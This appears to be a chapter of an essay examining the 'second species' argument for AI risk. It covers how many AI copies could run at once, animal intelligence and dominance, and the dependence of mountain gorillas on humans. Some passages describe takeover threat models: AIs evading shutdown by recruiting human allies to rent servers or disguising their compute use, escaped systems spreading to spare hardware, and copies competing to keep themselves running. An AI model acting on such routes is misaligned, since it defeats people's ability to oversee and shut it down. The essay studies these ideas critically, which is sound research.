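Words per second can also overstate an AI's speed advantage. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a person gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour of thinking. The model therefore needed roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person to complete the same task, which cancels much of the advantage of producing them quickly.

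Even so, a moderate gain in speed could add up. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking a thousand times faster, with computers that keep pace. He asks what they could do after the equivalent of 500 or 1,000 years, which would pass in a year or less of ordinary time. He grants that they would find it much harder to engage with the outside world. Bacterial cultures, for example, would still grow at their normal rate.

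Copies might also pool what they learn. An experienced surgeon can pass on her skill only slowly and incompletely, but Carlsmith points out that information moves between artificial systems more easily than between brains. If 100,000 copies each spent a day on a different problem, and a developer could merge the results into one model, every copy would have about 270 years of experience. This advantage is still mostly hypothetical. Smith concedes that current models do not learn continuously, so the others can use what one copy works out only if it leaves notes or the developer trains a new version on the records.

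Copies of one model start with the same goals, so they might avoid the bargaining and suspicion that slow human groups down. Ngo tells Filan that a collection of copies will be aligned if the first system is, and misaligned otherwise. If so, aligning one system could be enough, but a large population would offer people little more safety than a single system, because no copies would dissent and side with them.

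Identical goals do not always produce cooperation. Two people who each want the last seat in a lifeboat have the same goal in one sense, but it makes them rivals. Copies of an AI could likewise compete for scarce hardware if each wanted to keep itself running. They would not have this reason to compete if they all wanted the same outcome in the world, such as a cure for malaria.

Carlsmith notes that artificial systems don't have to tire after hours of work or degrade over decades. Human institutions lose experience whenever people retire, and even the most secure ruler eventually dies. A system that could preserve itself would face neither problem and could wait longer for an opportunity. Companies now replace their leading models within months, but they do so for commercial reasons, not because the technology requires it.

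### How many copies could run at once

A rough count needs only three numbers. Suppose that training a model took C arithmetic operations over T seconds. The machines must then have performed C/T operations a second. If one copy needs r operations a second to run, the same machines can run about this many copies at once:

N ≈ C / (T × r)

As a purely illustrative example, if training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations (C) over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the machines performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second (r), the same machines could run about 580,000 copies.

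The least certain input is r. Its value of 10¹⁴ is a rough guess at the computing power of a human brain, and nobody knows whether a human-level AI would need that much. If r were ten times higher, the answer would fall to 58,000, and if it were ten times lower, the answer would rise to 5.8 million. The formula also assumes the machines run copies as efficiently as they trained the model. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes chips running models reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak performance.

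Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, reached a much larger number by the same kind of reasoning. He also set r at 10¹⁴, but C at 10³⁰, 2,000 times the figure in the example. Dividing C by r gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing to run some 300 million copies for a year each. The example's value of C would give only about 160,000 copies for a year.

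Karnofsky's inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the cost of training very capable AI partly from comparisons with the brain. He assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036, and he says a later date would only raise the number of copies. The harder human-level AI is to train, the more hardware its makers will have when they succeed, and the more copies there will be from the start. If it needed far less training than he assumed, there would be fewer copies at first.

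The several hundred million AI copies Karnofsky describes would equal more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to grow, because copies that do skilled work could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run on less of it. He asks readers to imagine a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people should worry about them, and likewise about AIs without bodies.

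Epoch AI starts from hardware that companies already own or are about to build. In 2025 it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that GPT-5 could do. It estimated GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted that to workers in two ways. The first used the roughly 240,000 tokens a human gets through in eight hours of thinking, which gave 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 actually consumed on software tasks, which gave 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have given about 100,000 workers.

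*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate for the whole industry. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many AI chips manufacturers can make, because the supply of this memory limits chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Agents running around the clock would work about four times the hours of full-time employees. Li and Bye warn that slow construction of data centres could delay much of this.

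| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Copies on the machines that trained a model, with illustrative inputs | 580,000 at once |
| Karnofsky | Copies of the first human-level system, on the computing used to train it | About 300 million for a year each |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Worker-equivalents at OpenAI, only on tasks GPT-5 could do | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Agents on the most capable models, on memory shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million at once |
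| AI 2027 | Superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, on 6 percent of one company's computing | 1 million |

Only the worked example and Karnofsky's figure count copies of a system assumed to be human-level. Epoch AI's figures count copies of existing models, which cannot do everything a person can, and the AI 2027 forecast assumes a system much more capable than a person. All five estimates depend on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the table is better evidence that there would be a great many copies than it is for any particular number.

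These totals will probably keep rising for some time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of human-level AI fell at a similar rate, a population that began in the hundreds of thousands would soon grow.

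### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The resources used to train the model could run millions of copies, which would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Some groups of copies might have extra training for particular jobs.

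Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should make of 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. They would take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries took. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. For him, the key question is whether they would choose to, since the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to very strange in their motives. He doubts a lack of bodies would stop them, since people already carry out many actions for others they have never met.

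The image is persuasive partly because it combines speed, numbers and quality. A country of 50 million ordinary people in a data centre would be much less alarming, and that case tests whether copying alone is enough. Amodei also sells AI, which gives him an interest in people believing it will be this capable, though sellers rarely describe their own products as possible national security threats, as he does.

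At the end of 2026, data centres were running many copies of AI models that fell short of genius. In November, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee. Running more copies helps only if the failures are occasional and somebody can tell which attempts succeeded.

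People also still decided what most of the copies did. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, but these answered unrelated requests from millions of people. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans in 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. They chose what to delegate, much as a manager does. Copies working separately for so many people are very different from a country, even if there are as many of them as a country has people.

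### Why a million copies are not a million times better

Many jobs can be only partly divided among copies. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, a million copies can finish it at most ten times faster than one copy, because that tenth takes as long as ever. Research has a further difficulty, which Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A firm that doubles all its inputs can produce twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second is mostly worthless. Twice as many researchers will make twice the progress only if someone can find them different things to do and then combine the results.

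Research also uses things other than researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which the pace of AI software progress, Y, depends on research labour, L, and computing power, K. With equal weights on the two, the formula is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If it is negative, neither can fully replace the other. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and L and K both start at 1, so that Y is also 1. If K stays at 1 while the number of AI researchers grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches ½ raised to the power −5, which is 32. Forethought therefore gives a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace, however many AIs join the work and however brilliant they are.

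That ceiling is still high enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. But it would be 4 if ρ were −0.5 and 1,024 if ρ were −0.1, so small disagreements about how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of computing power lead to very different forecasts.

Running speed gets around some of these limits, because a fast copy finishes a sequence of steps sooner. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million at normal speed, but they can fit a year of consecutive thought into about a week. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares two imaginary AI companies, one with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work, the other with 800 and a week. Anyone who expects the second company to achieve far less should expect automated researchers with much more time to achieve far more. But someone who thinks the two companies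 would do about equally well, perhaps because both would mostly be waiting for computers, should expect little from automation.

Working together also takes time. Among 580,000 copies there are about 170 billion pairs, so no copy could keep up with all the others. Like people, they would need managers, summaries and divisions, and would lose information at each stage. Faster copies could read reports more quickly, but they would probably also write more of them.

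Copies share their mistakes, too. Suppose that each of 101 people has a 30 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one in ten thousand questions. If 101 copies of one model share the same false belief, a vote among them will be no better than asking one. A model's answers do vary somewhat between attempts, so repetition can catch a slip in arithmetic, but it is much less useful against a misconception that came from training. Shared flaws would also let an opponent who found a way to fool one copy fool them all.

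Finally, every copy needs chips and electricity, which people own, whereas the visitor in the stone-age example brought his own body and could gather his own food. Epoch AI found that four companies that design AI chips took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging by value in 2025. It also estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. A single model could therefore fill all the available machines only if rival companies agreed to run it or failed to keep it out.

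Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers and that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would find a way around it. Copies might recruit human allies to rent servers in their own names, or make a company's machines appear to be doing ordinary work. Running very few copies would carry a different risk, which he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Any system that escaped would have a great deal of hardware to spread to.

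These replies assume that the AIs already want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, as Karnofsky says at the start. Without that assumption, 300 million copies are a very large workforce that depends on its employers to keep it running.

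## Why humans, and not other animals, control so much of the world

According to step (2), humans control other species because humans are more intelligent. Intelligence is clearly part of the reason, since a gorilla could not run a logging company however much time and advice it had. But step (2) has to support a forecast about AI, and that forecast depends on how intelligence led to control. There are at least three possible explanations.

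One explanation is that humans are individually more intelligent than other animals. A human reasons, plans and invents better than a gorilla, and human power is roughly the sum of those individual advantages. If so, an AI should gain power soon after it outperforms individual people, with little help, and a larger lead should bring it more power.

Another explanation credits cumulative culture and large-scale cooperation. Hardly anyone could make a steel knife from rocks, but almost anyone can buy one from strangers who use methods developed over thousands of years. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, quoted in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, traces this culture and cooperation to "shared intentionality", the human capacity to hold a goal and a plan in common with someone else. If this explanation is right, a clever newcomer without a society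 would gain very little control. It would overtake humans only if it and others like it could build up knowledge and work together better than human societies do.

A third possibility is that humans crossed a single threshold, most likely language. On this view, humans reason only somewhat better than other apes, but only humans can combine words into an unlimited number of sentences. Language alone would let them exchange complex ideas and pass them on to their children, and after enough generations the gap between humans and apes would look enormous. But a species can acquire language only once, so an AI could not repeat that leap, even if it thought faster or more accurately than people. AI might then produce a great many geniuses but nothing as far beyond humans as humans are beyond gorillas.

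These explanations overlap. People pass on most culture through language, and intelligence, in the sense relevant to this argument, already includes learning and communicating. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which abilities mattered and whether having more of them would bring more control.

### Apes and small children take the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the individual explanation against the cultural one in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, such as better memory and faster learning, small children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If humans instead evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, then at some age before schooling, children should be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already far better at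 dealing with people.

They tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took the same 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total over several days. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. In one, the animal or child had to keep track of a reward after its location changed. The social tests covered learning by watching, communicating, and working out what someone else sees or intends. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the individual tests.

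| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All physical tests* | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward after a hidden move | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| *All social tests* | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after seeing it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
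| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children and chimpanzees had the same average score on the physical tests, and the orangutans did worse. On the social tests, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. The cultural explanation predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a simple difference in general intelligence.

However, much of the social gap comes from one test, learning by watching, which the researchers weighted equally with communication and understanding other minds. Without that test, the gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. This supports the cultural explanation in one way, because copying is the skill a culture most needs to keep what it has learned. But it also means that the children were not twice as good at social thinking in general. Chimpanzees may also be better at social thinking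 than the battery showed. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked in anticipation towards where a person wrongly believed an object was.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean humans specialise in understanding causes that cannot be seen, such as other people's thoughts. The children also beat the apes at judging causes when they did not have to handle a tool, as in the noise test. Understanding hidden causes would help with physics and engineering as much as with culture, so individual intelligence would have a larger role in the explanation.

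The children's age limits the conclusion further. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, and Herrmann and colleagues think this is mainly because children use their social skills to learn what their elders know. But children's brains also keep growing after age two and a half. Separating the effects of growth from those of culture would require raising children without any culture, which would be unethical. The few reported cases of children who grew up without human company are poor evidence, because such extreme neglect itself does lasting damage.

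Social skill is not enough to produce cumulative culture either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and dogs have built up no technology. Ravens match great apes in both areas, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and they have built up no technology either. Even the apes in the experiment, which grew up in close contact with people and their tools and habits, picked up very little of what makes people powerful.

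The source of the children's advantage is also unclear. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that it began in the first year of life. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore by itself, while a human baby is curious but nearly immobile, so it watches its caregivers and develops a habit of learning from them. If this is right, part of what sets humans apart is a way of learning that comes from early experience. Developers might be able to give a machine something similar through training, without first building a better brain.

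The individual and cultural explanations may be compatible over the long run. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related species living under similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. The researchers think that animals with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. Something like this could have happened in human evolution, during which brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years (*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*). Useful knowledge would have favoured brains that could absorb it, and those better brains would have added to the knowledge. A rival hypothesis is that people needed larger brains mainly to outwit one another.

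### Modern brains without modern power

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, in country that had long fed the Yandruwandha people. They ate plenty of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha made into flour, but they grew weaker, probably because they left out steps that make it safe to eat. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party came. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this in his book *The Secret of Our Success* to argue that people depend on inherited local knowledge far more than on their own intelligence.

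Burke and Wills were already exhausted, and they might have worked out how to prepare nardoo if they had been healthy and had a few years to experiment. But King survived by joining people who already knew how to live there, which did not require him to be any cleverer than the other two.

Humans have existed for around 300,000 years and have farmed for about 12,000, so for some 96 percent of that time they had brains much like today's but no farms, cities or writing. The writer David Chapman uses this history to challenge the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for most of their existence, and that the growth in human power since then, especially since the industrial revolution, owes almost nothing to better brains.

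Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. They spread to nearly every kind of land on Earth, and they may have wiped out many of its largest animals long before farming began. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) describes a wave of extinctions during about the last 115,000 years, which researchers usually attribute to human hunting, a changing climate or both. It was worst in the Americas and Oceania, where the animals had never encountered humans before. If hunters were largely responsible, small bands of people with spears could already drive species such as the giant ground sloths to extinction. That power did not give them control, though, because they presumably could not have decided to preserve those species.

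Chapman's argument is strongest as an explanation of when human power grew. If brains barely changed while that power grew enormously, a change in brains cannot have caused the growth. Brains still matter, though, because chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and built nothing comparable. A certain level of intelligence seems to have made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the growth in human power, slowly at first and later very fast.

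After humans evolved modern brains, they took thousands of generations to take over the world, which suggests that individual intelligence was not enough. A machine might go through the same process much faster, but human history doesn't show that a lead in intelligence brings control by itself or right away.

### Do more intelligent animals do better?

If greater intelligence generally led to control, we should see signs of it among other animals. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. AI Impacts compares elephants with moths, and its lead author, Katja Grace, has also compared elephants with gnats. Elephants don't rule gnats, and have no obviously greater control over the environment than gnats do.

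Someone defending step (2) can answer that these animals hardly compete. Elephants want nothing that moths have, whereas humans want the gorillas' forest. They can add that intelligence brings control only once a species is clever enough for technology, which neither chimpanzees nor elephants are. Both replies are reasonable, but the second changes the rule to one on which species above a certain level of intelligence control those below it. AI that surpassed humans would not push humans below that level, and they would still have their technology. To conclude that AI would control them, one would need a further reason to think that, among beings clever enough for technology, the most intelligent control the others. Comparing chimpanzees with mice, or humans with gorillas, does not provide that reason.

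Biologists have studied whether bigger brains help animals survive, which is a milder version of the question. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, collected 446 cases in which people released a mammal species outside its native range. They counted an introduction as a success if the animals founded a lasting population, which happened in 343 cases.

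The researchers compared each species' brain with the size expected for its body, because large animals have large brains whether or not they are clever. Species with larger brains by this measure were more successful, while brain weight alone did not predict success. If brain size made no difference, a link this strong would turn up by chance about 3 percent of the time, or about half a percent after the researchers allowed for other influences. The number of animals released was even more clearly linked to success, which suggests that a larger brain is one advantage among several. The result may not extend beyond birds and mammals. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes an analysis of 39 introduced fish species in which success depended on how many young a species had and how much it invested in them, not on brain size.

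A larger brain does not seem to protect mammals from extinction in a world controlled by humans. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared the relative brain sizes of 474 living mammal species with their positions on the Red List, which ranks species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". It used path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct effects from effects that pass through another variable. Species with larger brains for their bodies were more vulnerable, and the effect was mostly indirect. They have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear fewer at a time, so their numbers recover slowly from losses. The study found no direct benefit from a larger brain, and in primates it also found a direct link with greater risk.

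Large brains have drawbacks. In adult humans, the brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses nearly 20 percent of its energy. In an experiment that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite, guppies bred for large brains had 19 percent fewer offspring than those bred for small ones. González-Suárez told Inside Science that the team had expected other smart animals to be doing well, since humans are. Abelson reported a similar pattern the same year in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, with the effect strongest in small species.

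Abelson later found the opposite in carnivores over the previous 40 million years, as UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* reports. In most of these species, including those about the size of a weasel, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, though it made little difference for the largest tenth. He thinks humans have since changed what drives extinction so much that their effect outweighs any advantage of a large brain.

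A study of large mammals by Dembitzer and colleagues complicates this account, because larger brains seem to have helped species survive even though many of them met human hunters. The researchers compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, estimating brain size from the volume of the skull cavity. After they adjusted for broad differences between groups such as carnivores and primates, the living species had brains 53 percent larger on average than extinct species of similar body size. The difference fell to 14 percent when they accounted more fully for how closely species were related. Body size mattered more, but brain size helped to explain, for example, why today's elephants survived while the smaller-brained American mastodon did not.

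A good brain may help an animal avoid a hunter with a spear but not a bulldozer clearing its habitat. This could explain why the findings differ, but nobody has tested it directly. None of the studies measures control, because an animal can survive very well without deciding what happens to other species. People had introduced the mammals in Sol's database to their new habitats, mostly on purpose. The studies give step (2) some support by showing that good brains often help animals, but they provide no example of a nonhuman species that became dominant through intelligence.

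Orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals alive, but their intelligence has not kept them safe from humans, who have far more power. If AI gained a similar advantage in power, this evidence gives no reason to think that being the second most intelligent species would protect humans. But the main cause that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues identify, slow breeding, puts animals at risk through hunting and habitat loss, and the studies provide no evidence about whether AI would subject humans to either.

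### The trouble with a single case

Only one species has come to control so much of the world. Humans differ from every other living species in intelligence, but also in complex language, the control of fire, cooperation among strangers, and the combination of free hands with accurate throwing. No other species has some of these traits and lacks the rest, so nobody can compare cases to see which traits produced human dominance and which merely accompanied it.

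The Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second case. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, but they died out around 40,000 years ago as modern humans spread through Europe and Asia. The two populations interbred, so modern humans did not simply replace them. Modern humans may have thought better in some way that brain size doesn't reveal, and they may also have had larger groups, wider trade or more children. The Neanderthals' disappearance fits any of these explanations.

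A single case also can't show how much control a given amount of intelligence brings. The gap between gorillas and humans is compatible with control rising steeply with intelligence, in which case a modest lead over humans might be decisive. It is also compatible with control leveling off once a species has language and technology, in which case even a very large lead might bring little more control.

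This uncertainty is a poor reason for confidence that AI will be harmless. According to one common argument, humans must be close to the minimum level of intelligence needed to build a civilisation, because their less intelligent ancestors would have built one earlier if they could. Spoken language may also be a crude tool, since it is slow and ambiguous. On this view, minds could be much more intelligent than humans, and might cross another threshold as important as language, such as gaining the ability to merge their knowledge directly.

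That argument makes it plausible that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, though conditions other than intelligence could also have delayed it. For instance, the climate became warmer and more stable shortly before farming began. Even if much greater intelligence than ours is possible, we would still know little about what a mind could do with it.

### Alice and Bob

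Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the cultural explanation as an objection to the case for existential risk from AI. She compares Alice, a genius who lives in the stone age, with Bob, a person of average ability in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and nearly any information he wants.

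Most of Bob's power came not from his own intelligence but from that of Alice and everyone who lived between them, because people shared and saved their small discoveries. Bob also benefits from much better coordination. Alice might at most hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks, instant messages and the internet. Grace doesn't try to settle whether coordination is itself a product of intelligence, but she argues that Bob's own intelligence didn't produce it.

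She concludes that if someone built a machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else, we should expect it to do about as well as Alice. Human-level intelligence by itself gets "nearly nothing", or, as she also puts it, a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.

The same reasoning applies to a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human. Grace thinks people imagine that such a machine would soon have somewhat better technology than humans have, and that this confuses what one person does with what a society does. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. So we should not expect an entity slightly more intelligent than one person to invent a better weapon alone, and anyone who does underestimates the labor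 needed by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

She allows for an exception when a result depends on the single best mind in a field. If several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first AI that can will surpass all of society while being only slightly better than the best individual. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 comes fairly close to this, although Claude worked with a mathematician and drew on everything earlier mathematicians had written. Building a bomb, a factory or an army is different, because thousands of people have to do thousands of different things.

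Alice and Bob show how much culture matters among humans, but step (2) compares humans with other species. An average chimpanzee in present-day America lives among the same shops, banks and telephones as Bob but can use none of them. If a keeper brings it fruit from overseas, the keeper has the power to get that fruit, and the chimpanzee does not. Bob's cultural inheritance is so valuable to him only because he has the intelligence to use it. So although culture explains why Bob is more powerful than Alice, intelligence must be part of why he is more powerful than the chimpanzee.

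Grace's example is also more about comfort than control. Bob can order a sofa, but he can't decide whether his city builds a dam or his country goes to war. His influence within his society depends on his position in it, and other members have far more influence than he does.

### What AI inherits

Unlike Alice, a new language model starts with access to much of what people have learned since the stone age, because developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing. If cumulative culture is the main source of human power, AI already has a large part of what made humans powerful.

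Grace accepts most of this. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so she thinks they may be in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual minds would suggest. AI systems can also be copied, which increases their advantage further.

Some of the knowledge people inherit isn't written down. They learn by imitating others and working beside them, and much knowledge exists only in objects and arrangements. In Grace's example, a factory's owner benefits from its designers' thinking without being able to explain it, and an AI that reads the internet would know even less about it. She expects AI systems to be able to learn such things too if they have the same opportunities as people. That may take a while in a laboratory or a steelworks, where someone has to let the AI watch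 the work, attempt it and make mistakes.

The larger difficulty is that humans also keep their accumulated knowledge. An AI that has read every book only matches the civilisation that wrote them, and needs something more to get ahead. Grace argues that it would normally have no reason to build up a separate stock of knowledge, just as a household today sells its labour and buys what it needs instead of developing its own technology. People would sell and use whatever the AI discovered, which would add to the knowledge available to everyone. Humans could therefore share in AI's discoveries, whereas gorillas never shared in human ones.

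This is a good reply to the idea of one brilliant machine far outpacing the rest of the world, but it works less well for a large population of AIs, which could do much of their business with one another. Companies already keep trade secrets when that is more profitable than selling them, and AIs or their owners could do the same. People can't always understand published results, either. According to Maynard, nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof. If more and more of science were like this, people might own the results and still depend on AI to tell them what to do with them.

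Grace's objection changes what has to be true for the second species argument to work, but does not refute it. To gain most kinds of power, AI systems would have to outdo human civilisation as a whole, including its institutions, its equipment and whatever AI tools people use, rather than just the best individual human. They would have to add to knowledge and coordinate their work better than people do. The objection therefore counts heavily against a sudden takeover by a single system slightly above human level, and much less against a gradual one by very many systems. Whether people would allow those systems the money, rights and positions through which Bob gets his share is a separate question.

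Which explanation is right also matters for safety. If the danger came from one overwhelming mind, people could do little once it existed. If it came from many moderately capable systems sharing what they learned, developers could limit which systems exchange information and decide what goes into the next model's training. These limits would have to come early, because a group already far more capable than any human organisation might be as hard to manage as a single superintelligence. At the end of 2026, they were still easy to impose in one respect, because models that could not learn continuously did not automatically absorb one another's discoveries.

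## How other species came to depend on humans

Humans guard mountain gorillas, kill rhinos for their horns, breed chickens by the billion and have never managed to get rid of rats. The second species argument usually relies on a comparison with one animal, and its prediction depends heavily on which one. People living like gorillas in a national park would have very different lives from people living like farmed chickens, though neither group would be in charge.

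Here, a species depends on humans if human decisions largely determine whether it survives and how it lives, and the species can do little to change them.

### Mountain gorillas

In 1968 a project to grow pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide, took 10,000 hectares from the Parc National des Volcans, the Rwandan part of the gorillas' forest in the Virunga mountains. Plumptre and Williamson (2001), in *Conservation-oriented research in the Virunga region*, report that the park shrank to 46 percent of its original size in about a decade. Harcourt and Curry-Lindahl, in *Conservation of the Mountain Gorilla and its Habitat in Rwanda*, estimated in 1979 that the Virunga gorilla population had fallen in twenty years from 400–500 to fewer than 250, mainly because farming had taken over parkland.

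The farmers wanted the land and had no hostility toward gorillas. Similarly, poachers set snares in the forest for antelope and sometimes caught gorillas instead. Other killings were deliberate. Plumptre and Williamson recount that 18 gorillas died in 1968 and 1969 when people tried to capture infants.

In 1979 officials announced plans to clear another 52 square kilometres of forest for cattle. Conservationists responded by starting a tourism programme, so that the gorillas would "pay for themselves". Researchers also found that the forest provided about a tenth of Rwanda's water catchment while covering half a percent of the country's land, and that farming all of it would make room for only one more year of population growth.

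The Virunga gorilla population grew from about 250 in 1981 to nearly 400 in 2008. In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) identified which kind of protection was responsible for the growth. Rangers patrolled the whole forest and removed over 1,500 snares a year. The forest had more than 20 times the global average number of staff for its area. Some gorillas lived in "habituated" groups, which had grown used to people through repeated harmless contact, and these gorillas received much more protection. Guards eventually stayed with each habituated group throughout the day, and vets treated the gorillas' snare wounds and respiratory infections.

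Between 1967 and 2008, the habituated gorillas increased by 4.1 percent a year, after an adjustment for animals that changed groups, while the rest declined by 0.7 percent a year. At those rates, the habituated population would double in about 17 years, and the rest would halve in about a century.

Vets treated habituated gorillas 112 times. If every treated animal had died instead, their growth rate would have been 2.2 percent, so veterinary care explains at most 40 percent of the difference in growth between the two populations (1.9 of 4.8 percentage points). Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to better protection from poachers. Nobody assigned gorillas to the two kinds of care at random, so other differences may have contributed, though the researchers found little effect from chance, food supply or group size. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the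 Virunga Massif* describes the same pattern in later years, with the population growing by 3 to 4 percent a year from 2003 to 2016, almost entirely in habituated groups.

The last completed censuses found 604 mountain gorillas in the Virungas in 2015 and 459 in the separate Bwindi-Sarambwe forest in 2018, a total of 1,063, according to Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population*. IGCP (2025), a coalition of conservation organisations, announced a new survey of Bwindi-Sarambwe. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official says preliminary census data show further growth, but he was still waiting for the final results on 1 October 2026.

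This recovery could quickly reverse without sustained human protection, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). It also reports that Grauer's gorilla, a closely related subspecies in the Democratic Republic of Congo, has declined by roughly 60 percent in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. The two subspecies are presumably about equally intelligent, so their fortunes must differ mostly because of what the people around them did.

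Mountain gorillas also can't decide how much land they have. The population in Rwanda has outgrown its park, according to AWF's *Volcanoes National Park's Life-Giving Forest* (2026), and gorillas now come into conflict with farmers and one another. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* notes that dense human settlement leaves them very little room to expand.

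Humans in the same position as these species would live wherever the machines had no better use for the land, perhaps with excellent medical care. They might live well for centuries, but they would have no say over the boundaries of that land, and they would be safe only as long as the machines had a reason to protect them.

### Rhinos

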